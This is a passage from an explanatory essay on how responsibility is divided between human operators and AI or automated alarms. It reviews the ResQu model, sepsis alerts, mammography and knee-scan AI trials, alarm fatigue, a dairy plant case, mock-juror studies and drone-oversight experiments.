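| A person alone would also have failed | The person who decided | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| A person alone would have succeeded | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The nurse would probably have judged the patient healthy without the alarm, so the death counts as inevitable. Because the system had flagged the case, responsibility falls on the nurse. This is almost the opposite of Douer and Meyer's verdict that dismissing the alarm was fully reasonable. It is also odd to call the death inevitable, since a nurse who obeyed the alarm would have saved the patient.

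The mismatch arises partly because Qi and colleagues designed their categories for systems that make the easy decisions and pass uncertain ones to a person, like the essay-grading language model in their example. A sepsis alarm instead warns a person that a patient probably has sepsis.

Their categories work better when the alarm stays silent. If it misses a patient whose sepsis a nurse would have noticed on an ordinary round, responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging, which could be the maker or a hospital that changed the threshold. Because the AI can't bear its share, Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, but they don't propose how to divide it.

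A bad threshold can also do harm by producing so many false alarms that the nurse stops checking them. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to split the effect of one action into parts that pass through other agents' behaviour and parts that pass through the environment. On a ward, this method might show how much of the threshold's effect came through the nurse's loss of trust in the alarm. But it would require a credible model of how that nurse would have behaved after fewer false alarms.

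### When the operator tires

An investigator who uses the wrong value for the nurse's sensitivity can get a very different result. Suppose fatigue had reduced the nurse's d′ from 1.5 to 0.5. The same reading would be much weaker evidence against sepsis. By Douer and Meyer's formulas, the combined probability of sepsis would rise from 8% to about 51%, the nurse's share of the information would fall from 79% to about 30%, and the reasonability of silencing the alarm would fall from 1 to less than 0.01.

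These figures assume that the nurse knew how tired they were and could compensate by trusting the alarm more. Tired people may not know how tired they are, and the low score would then count against the nurse for a problem the hospital's rota caused.

Saad and Meyer's dynamic model allows for such changes. It estimates how strongly the automation influences the operator's decision and derives the operator's causal responsibility from that influence. An investigator using it would still have to estimate how sensitive the nurse was at the time of the alarm.

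Later experiments suggest that operators' beliefs about the machine also matter. In *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made a series of linked decisions with a machine's advice. They largely followed sensible rules, but they relied on their own estimates of the machine's accuracy, which were sometimes wrong. Most made up their minds at the first stage, so later advice may have had little effect.

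A fair score of a past decision should therefore use the error rates that the operator had good reason to believe. At Kenwood, calling an officer looks much more reasonable for someone who believed the software's 90% figure than for someone who knew how few alerts had needed the police. If a maker or employer gave operators the wrong figure, anyone who scored them using the true error rates would be blaming them for trusting it.

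The operator's official role also affects behaviour. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, found in an experiment with 400 participants that people tended to contribute less when they only supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. Douer and Meyer's original theory gives approving and vetoing the same score, but real operators may behave differently in the two roles, and the employer usually assigns the role.

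### The evidence each measure needs

| Measure | What an investigator has to know |
|---|---|
| Share of the information | The base rate, the classifier's error rates, the operator's sensitivity and what the operator observed |
| Reasonability | All of that, and the payoff for each outcome |
| Degree of responsibility | What each person did, and what would have happened if they had acted differently |
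| Degree of blame | All of that, and what the person knew or should have known |
| Ability to guarantee prevention | Each person's options and the order in which they acted |
| Shapley share | Each person's options, and the probability of harm for every combination |
| Structural causal blameworthiness | Error rates and costs with and without the system, and whether a person alone would have made the same mistake |
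| Dynamic model | How sensitive the person and the classifier were at each stage |

The measures based on each person's options are the most practical after an accident, because staff rules and a timeline supply much of the necessary information. They can show that a nurse had no power to prevent a death, which helps the nurse's defence. But when the nurse did have that power, the measures don't show whether using it would have been sensible.

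Reasonability comes closer to answering that question, but it requires evidence that hospitals rarely have. An alarm log may record the classifier's score and the time of the nurse's response, but not how the patient looked. In the worked example, the operator's reading was well below the average for noise, which corresponds to a patient who looks healthier than most people without sepsis. If the patient had looked only as healthy as the average person without sepsis, the combined probability would have been about 45%, and dismissing the alarm would have scored roughly 0.1 instead of 1. To find out how the patient looked, the investigator would have to rely on the nurse's memory after the nurse had learned that the patient died.

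## Whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

It is fair to blame an operator for obeying a false alarm or dismissing a true one only if the operator could have done better. Operators who review a machine's output can correct its mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the operator corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its correct outputs. The operator's net gain per case is then:

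gain = (e × c) − ((1 − e) × s)

Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and its operator catches half of its mistakes. The operator still makes the results worse overall if they wrongly change more than about one in 200 of the machine's correct outputs. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it needs weights when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

### Two experiments with students

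Douer and Meyer tested the predictions of their ResQu model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle on a screen, which represented an item. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classifier had judged the item. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. After every trial they learned whether they had been right.

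The lengths overlapped heavily for half of the students, which gave them a d′ of 1, and less for the other half, which gave them a d′ of 2.3. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak classifier and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 of each were mainly for practice. Four in ten items were defective.

| Participant's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best possible joint d′ | Joint d′ reached |
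|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted the order of the four pairings correctly, and three of the measured scores were within 13 points of the prediction. The exception was the pairing of weak participants with the strong classifier, where the participants would have done better by copying the light every time.

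An ideal participant in their position would almost never overrule the light, except when a rectangle was extremely long or short. The ideal gap between the thresholds for red and green lights was 3.9 standard deviations. The participants' gap was 2.0, so they overruled the light on much weaker evidence.

Signal detection theory predicts that participants using those average thresholds would make more mistakes than the strong classifier alone. In every 1,000 items, the classifier shows the wrong light about 125 times. Participants would correct about 39 of these mistakes but overrule about 58 of the 875 correct lights. They had some useful information, because they would overrule about 31% of wrong lights and only about 7% of correct ones, but correct lights outnumbered wrong ones by seven to one. An ideal participant would overrule only about 15 lights in 1,000 and make about three fewer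 mistakes than the classifier.

Douer and Meyer attribute the excessive overruling to overconfidence. The weak participants noticed that the strong classifier was better than the weak one, and they rated their own contribution lower when they worked with the strong one. They seem to have known they were adding less, but not to have realised they were making the results worse.

The second experiment tested what happens when the classifier's threshold doesn't suit the operator. Thirty other students, all with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, worked with two classifiers that both had a d′ of 2.3. One used the threshold that was best for the participants. The other had a threshold (β) of 0.03, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. The model predicted responsibility scores of 12% with the matching threshold and 73% with the mismatched one, but the measured scores were 43%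 and 85%.

The 43% is close to the 46% from the first experiment, so the overconfidence is less likely to be due to chance. With the mismatched classifier, participants had good reason to rely on themselves when the light was red, because a red light was right only 51% of the time. But they also distrusted the green light, which was right 99% of the time. Their average threshold implies that they would reject about one in seven intact items that got a green light.

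The participants were students with little at stake, judging a rectangle whose only feature was its length. Professionals might do better, since a nurse, for example, can notice things about a patient that no sensor records. But they might also do worse, because few workplaces tell people within seconds whether they were right.

### Breast screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer work with far lower base rates, and the largest trial of AI in this setting had good results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the rest, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, AI assigned each mammogram to one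 or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports the trial's figures. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

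The MASAI trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. They may have corrected the AI often, or most of the benefit may have come from the AI.

Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham looked directly at the AI's mistakes in a much smaller experiment. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On those missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less searching on these images.

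False alarms had the opposite effect. The readers' median specificity on those images was 21% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. In the terms used for alarms, they relied too much on the absence of a warning but did not comply too much with warnings. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference summary of the work, recommends taking this difference into account when setting the AI's threshold.

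Another explanation is that readers became less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity at once. Because every reader worked alone first, the design can't separate the AI's effect from other changes between the rounds. The set also contained far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see. Still, the 21% figure means that unaided readers usually misread the images that the AI got wrong too.

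Other radiologists appear to have trusted AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with almost 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, and a panel then discussed every mammogram that any of the three had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these results:

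| Who flagged the mammogram | Share the panel recalled for tests | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the panel recalled 360 of the 629 women whom two radiologists had flagged, and 244 of the 632 whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged. At the rates in the table, those recalls found about nine cancers in the first group and about 61 in the second.

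A panel that recalls only the women with the most suspicious AI flags should find a high share of cancers among them, even if the flags it rejects are harmless. A high share therefore doesn't show that the panel dismissed many real cancers that the AI had found. The investigators also suggest that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The only way to tell whether the panel dismissed many cancers is to count those that appear later among the women it did not recall, which the investigators planned to do.

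Experience seems to protect readers of medical scans from AI errors in some tasks but not others. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI alarms about bulging blood vessels in the brain made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of normal scans but had no such effect on very experienced readers. That study had only nine readers and 20 cases, and the supposed AI in the mammography experiment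 was wrong far more often than any product a hospital would keep using.

### Knee scans and the figure of 45.5%

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, a figure unrelated to the 45.5% for experienced radiologists. Bauer treats this as an example of human oversight failing in just the way European law anticipates, but the study's full results are much more favourable to the clinicians.

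Each clinician diagnosed the same 200 knees twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Whether they used AI first or second was random. The clinicians also saw each patient's medical history, and the AI displayed its confidence along with its diagnosis. Wang and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when a clinician who was right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This happened 132 times in 8,000 readings, accounting for 45.5% of the 290 errors made with AI.

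But without AI the same clinicians had made about 1,020 errors. The AI corrected the clinicians 833 times, more than six times as often as it misled them. The percentage of remaining errors in which the AI misled someone is a poor measure of how often people were misled, because it rises whenever the AI prevents more errors of other kinds.

The study's results also show what the clinicians added to the AI. The table compares the clinicians with the weak students who used the strong classifier, based on the estimate from the students' average thresholds.

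| Per 1,000 decisions | Students with the strong classifier | Clinicians reading knee scans |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's mistakes | 125 | 91 |
| Mistakes the person corrected | 39 | 61 |
| Correct outputs the person spoiled | 58 | 6 |
| Errors left at the end | 144 | 36 |

The clinicians corrected two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and changed fewer than 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy was 96% when they worked together, compared with an average of 87% for the clinicians alone and 91% for the AI alone. Pairing helps most when the person and the AI are nearly equally accurate, as they were here.

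Clinicians still did worse with the AI on the scans it got wrong, answering correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 77% alone. Their accuracy would have fallen further if they had all followed the AI. Some clinicians also changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, about 60 times in all. People evidently change their minds about difficult scans for other reasons, so the AI probably did not cause all 132 changes that Wang and colleagues counted as automation bias.

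The least specialised clinicians were misled most often, 4.5 times per 200 scans, compared with 1.6 for the experts. Many of the AI's misleading answers came with low confidence, and the researchers had warned everyone not to trust such answers. All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. An employer therefore can't find out by asking staff whether they are following bad advice.

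Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer when its score falls in a middle range where it misleads more often than it helps. They estimate that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the misleading events but only 9% of all errors. They calculated this by substituting each clinician's unaided answer and did not test it on people. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explore a similar idea, partly to protect groups of patients for whom a model is less accurate.

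The knee study took place in a laboratory, where clinicians looked for one injury and no patient depended on the answer. Two of the researchers worked for an AI company. The results show that skilled people can catch most of a good classifier's mistakes when reviewing scans is their only task, whereas a nurse on a busy ward has other tasks.

### Hospital alarms and sepsis alerts

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports over 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco. Most made no sound, but nurses still heard about 187 per bed each day. The researchers examined 12,671 of the alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% to be false. Hospitals have since changed their alarm settings, so the numbers on a given ward today may be quite different.

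Nurses exposed to many alarms become slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) reports that the more alarms a filmed nurse had recently received that needed no action, the longer the nurse took to reach the next one. Nurses with more alarms may also have had sicker patients and more to do, which would slow them down. Under either explanation, a slow response isn't good evidence that a nurse was careless.

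In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors who prescribe drugs by computer also override between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they see. We can't tell from the rate alone whether doctors are ignoring good alerts or the alerts are poor.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of patients' records and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. They judged about 92% of overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. This is probably because a doctor can ask whether a patient has taken a drug safely before, while kidney function shows up only in a blood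 test that the computer has already read. The reviewers did not measure how many patients came to harm.

People also miss mistakes that are in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, an article about the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of computerised heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs.

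The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used sepsis alerts, turned out to be a weak detector. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found a hit rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 2.9 for the invented sepsis alarm in earlier sections.

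With a classifier this weak, ResQu would assign nearly all responsibility to the nurse or doctor. But individual staff could hardly have known how weak it was, because they saw alerts one patient at a time and nobody told them about the two-thirds of sepsis cases that set off no alert. The check covered only one group of hospitals. It also measured only the model, so it doesn't show how well staff separated true alerts from false ones.

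Results from another sepsis system, TREWS, suggest that how staff respond to an alert matters. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study was not randomised. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that difference.

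### Child-welfare calls in Pennsylvania

The best evidence of operators catching a machine's mistakes in ordinary work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. A program searches the county's records on the family and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong.

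De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which the program didn't use, and could look through the family's records.

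The fault worked almost like an experiment because nobody chose which families would get wrong scores. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the program should have displayed, but even the correct score could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. The study therefore shows that screeners noticed when scores didn't fit the facts, but not whether their decisions made children safer.

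### When an operator adds something

Whether people had information the machine lacked explains more of these results than anything else. The Pennsylvania screeners had information from the call, and doctors who overrode allergy warnings probably knew something about the patient that the computer did not. The students had only a poor view of a rectangle, which the classifier could measure better, and they made the results worse. In breast screening, people and AI look at the same image and can make the same mistakes. The knee clinicians also shared an image with the AI, but they had each patient's history and were good at reading scans without help.

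That skill may fade if people stop using it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction and had no comparison group, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If AI did cause it, a hospital that introduces AI may slowly lose the expertise it relies on to catch the AI's mistakes.

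Independent information does little to help operators who don't have time to collect it. The knee clinicians spent about nine seconds on each scan when they used AI, and that was enough because everything they needed was on the screen. A nurse, by contrast, may need five minutes to walk to a bed and examine a patient. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check each alarm almost stopped ignoring alarms, but the checks slowed their other work.

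The students still trusted themselves too much even though they learned the right answer after every trial, which weakens the case for feedback. They may have needed different feedback, such as a running total of how often overruling the light had helped and how often it had hurt. General training may not be enough either. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Operators who never learn the outcome are probably even worse off, because they can't discover which of their habits are mistaken.

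Low base rates make the operator's task harder, mostly when the alarm is silent. In the sepsis screening programme for 100,000 patients, the alarm is silent for 94,915, of whom ten have sepsis. Suppose a nurse examined them all, found all ten cases and wrongly overruled the alarm for only one in 1,000 of the patients without sepsis. The nurse would still send about 95 healthy patients for treatment. Breast cancer screening works despite a low base rate partly because a recall leads to more tests and not directly to surgery, so wrongly overruling a silent alarm does less harm.

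An operator can fairly be asked to explain missing a machine's mistake if they had independent information, time to use it, a record of past results and enough real cases to learn from. Few nurses on a ward with constant alarms have all four. The final-decision view is therefore much more convincing for a specialist reading scans than for a nurse answering a monitor, even if the law gives both the final decision.

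### A study that could settle the rest

None of this research measures how often operators correct a machine's mistakes, and how often they wrongly override its correct outputs, in ordinary work where every patient's outcome is known. A hospital could collect that evidence by asking staff, for a random sample of cases, to record their own judgement before they see the classifier's output, then logging the output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI in examining lumps in the neck, recommends recording all three.

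Researchers would have to include patients for whom the alarm didn't sound and follow them long enough to find the cases it missed. To test the conditions separately, the hospital could randomly vary how much time staff had for each alarm and whether they received monthly figures on their own overrides. Without random variation, better results on quiet wards might be due to healthier patients rather than extra time.

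The hypothetical sepsis alarm misses one real case in ten, so such a study would need about 10,000 patients in intensive care, or two million in the screening programme, to collect 200 misses. Researchers could plant test cases to produce more mistakes, but staff may behave differently if they recognise the test cases.

National screening programmes are large enough to study this. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* reports that EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, is about to recruit patients. If such trials recorded each reader's first opinion as well as the final decision, they could show whether the readers or the AI found any extra cancers.

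## How observers assign blame, and what the fear of blame does to operators

Managers and jurors who judge an operator after an accident usually know how badly things went, but they often don't know how reliable the alarm was. The operator can still lose a job or a lawsuit because of their judgments. Operators who expect blame for ignoring an alarm may start to act on alarms they have good reason to think are false.

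### The dairy operator who obeyed

At the Israeli dairy, the operator's best policy was to obey one particular alert every time. Douer and colleagues asked staff there how responsible the operator would be if something went wrong.

The dairy keeps its milk in 30 containers. When a sensor indicates that one is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent to prepare it for new milk. This happens about 144 times a day across the plant. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. The alert is therefore right 99.975% of the time.

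An operator who doubts an alert can leave the control room, climb a ladder and look inside the container. That takes 15 minutes and costs the dairy 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Operators thought they could correctly judge from memory whether a container was empty about nine times in ten, but the alerts are so reliable that even when an operator believes one is false, there is a 99.8% chance that it is true. Checking would then cost 748 shekels on average, compared with about 11 for obeying. A rational operator always obeys, and so has a ResQu score of zero.

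Five employees, each with a different job, read about three imaginary incidents and rated how responsible the operator was for the loss.

| | Obeyed a false alert, container full | Obeyed a false alert, container partly full | Checked an alert that was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in shekels | 10,000 | 2,000 | 750 |
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
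| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production-line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

In the first incident, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour before the alert but was away from the control room when it came. The supervisor and both managers thought the operator should have consulted the shift manager before flushing. Their criticism has some merit, because a full container lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew about the refill would have doubted the alert. The calculation also leaves out the option of phoning. But the operator had no special reason to suspect this alert, and would have had to call about every one, nearly 3,900 times a month, to catch a single fault. If each call delayed cleaning by a minute, it would cost about 50 shekels and save little more than one. It would be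 better for the dairy's management to have the control screen show when each container was last refilled.

The supervisor and managers were more lenient about the second incident, but the loss was smaller and the alert was more plausible, because the last refill had been some hours earlier. We can't tell from their answers which of these differences mattered. By the study's arithmetic, the operator made the wrong choice only in the third incident. Yet most of the raters approved of the check, even though three of them held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator at this dairy could therefore face blame for checking a true alert as well as for obeying a false one.

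Each job had only one rater, so the ratings are anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The only person who excused the operator in the first two incidents was a control-room operator, who may have understood the alarm better than the others or sympathised with a colleague.

### Doing the task and watching it

Douer and colleagues compare the managers' ratings to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a laboratory test for this error, with 60 engineering students divided into pairs. One student in each pair, the actor, did the same rectangle-sorting task as in Douer and Meyer's earlier experiments, using a weak classifier and a strong one in turn. The weak classifier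 had a d′ of 1, the same as the actors, and the strong one had a d′ of 2.3. The other student, the observer, sat behind the actor and could see the rectangle, the classifier's light, the actor's choice and the result. Actors and observers then separately rated the actor's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility the ResQu model predicted | 69% | 12% |
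| Responsibility measured from the actors' choices | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own responsibility | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' responsibility | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers did not hold the actors more responsible overall than the actors held themselves, but their ratings depended less on the quality of the classifier. They gave slightly lower ratings than the actors did for work with the weak classifier and higher ones for work with the strong classifier. Observers also saw less of a difference when both groups compared the two classifiers at the end on a seven-point scale. Actors reported relying much more on the strong one (6.2), while observers thought the actors had relied on it only slightly more (5.0).

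It is less clear that the observers were wrong. Converted roughly into percentages, the actors' ratings fell from 58% with the weak classifier to 25% with the strong one, and the observers' from 53% to 35%, while the measured score fell from 81% to 49%. The actors judged the size of the change almost exactly, but the observers' rating for the strong classifier was closer to the measured 49%. Like the students in the earlier experiments, the actors overruled the strong classifier too often and apparently did not realise it. They also rated the weak classifier as worse than themselves, although it was exactly as good.

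This is thin evidence that observers are biased against operators. The questions were about how much the actor used and needed the classifier, not about blame, and no one was harmed. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Douer and Meyer found that participants rated another person in their position about as responsible as themselves, although the dairy study cites that experiment as showing the same tendency to hold other people more responsible than oneself. Those participants had all done the task, which may have helped them imagine what it was like for someone else.

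Studies of accidents may produce harsher judgments. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants rated how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. Each party had its own scale from 0 to 100, so a participant could blame the driver heavily without excusing the manufacturer. Participants also rated whether the driver could have taken control.

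### Mock jurors and radiologists

Jurors are the observers who matter in a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one story, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Some versions of each story had the radiologist working without AI. In others, an AI had either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

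The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harder on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than on one who made the same mistake without an AI. This may be fair, because the AI's flag was evidence, and ignoring good evidence is worse than never having had it. How much worse it is depends on how often the AI's flags are correct.

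Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This doesn't explain the 33% very well. If jurors had assumed that the AI was nearly perfect, learning that it sometimes missed a bleed should have made its agreement a weaker excuse for the radiologist, but fewer of them sided with the patient. Perhaps the error rate was low enough to convince them that the AI was very good and that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

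Lawyers will also disagree about which error rate a jury should hear. These jurors learned the false omission rate, the share of all-clear results that are wrong. When a condition is rare, that share is low even for a poor detector. The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, yet its results imply that about 95% of patients who triggered no alert did not have sepsis. The patient's lawyer could accurately quote the first figure, and the hospital's lawyer the second.

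#### Looking before the AI does

Bernstein's team then tested whether a different workflow would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had found. Some read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist looked at it first without AI and then again with it. In both versions, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

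Among jurors who read that the radiologist looked once, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those who read about two looks. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so the extra look removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether two looks would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

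A first look without AI may also be good medical practice, because the radiologist forms an opinion that the AI has not influenced. But it takes time, and a hospital might adopt it mainly for legal protection, whether or not it helped patients.

#### Following unusual advice

Jurors also seem willing to excuse doctors who follow AI. In an earlier experiment, described by Medical Xpress (2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give a standard or non-standard dose of a drug. In every version, the patient was harmed. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow AI's advice to depart from standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Jurors may therefore be more forgiving than a strict reading of the standard of care,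 under which a computer's recommendation would be a poor excuse for an unusual dose.

Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, which could change all these results. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, although lawyers negotiating a settlement still have to guess what a jury would decide. A more basic limitation is that the patient was harmed in every story. When a radiologist correctly overrules a false flag, the patient avoids needless tests and has no reason to sue, so courts see many cases where disagreeing with AI led to harm and almost none where it helped.

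### Overseers with only one option

Operators also judge themselves, and a machine that narrows their choices may change how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each of the ten short flights ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system disabled actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility.

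Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so the number of options seems not to have mattered as long as people had a choice. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract also reports no difference in ratings of the AI's responsibility, although the detailed results show one between the groups with one and six options.

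The group with one option made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI had removed all the wrong ones. Reducing the options from six to four or two had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all would not have saved the drone.

The nurses at Melissa Beebe's hospital could not override a sepsis alert alone, so their position was similar to that of the group with one option. The dairy's managers, by contrast, assigned full responsibility to an operator who had only one sensible option. If both patterns are common, managers may be relying on operators to catch mistakes when the operators no longer feel that this is their job.

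An employer could make operators feel responsible again by giving them a useless second option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a decision when they had no real alternative. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of having control. The participants were untrained and had nothing at stake. The questionnaire measured feelings rather than vigilance, so overseers who feel less responsible may be just as careful.

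### How a personal penalty changes the best response

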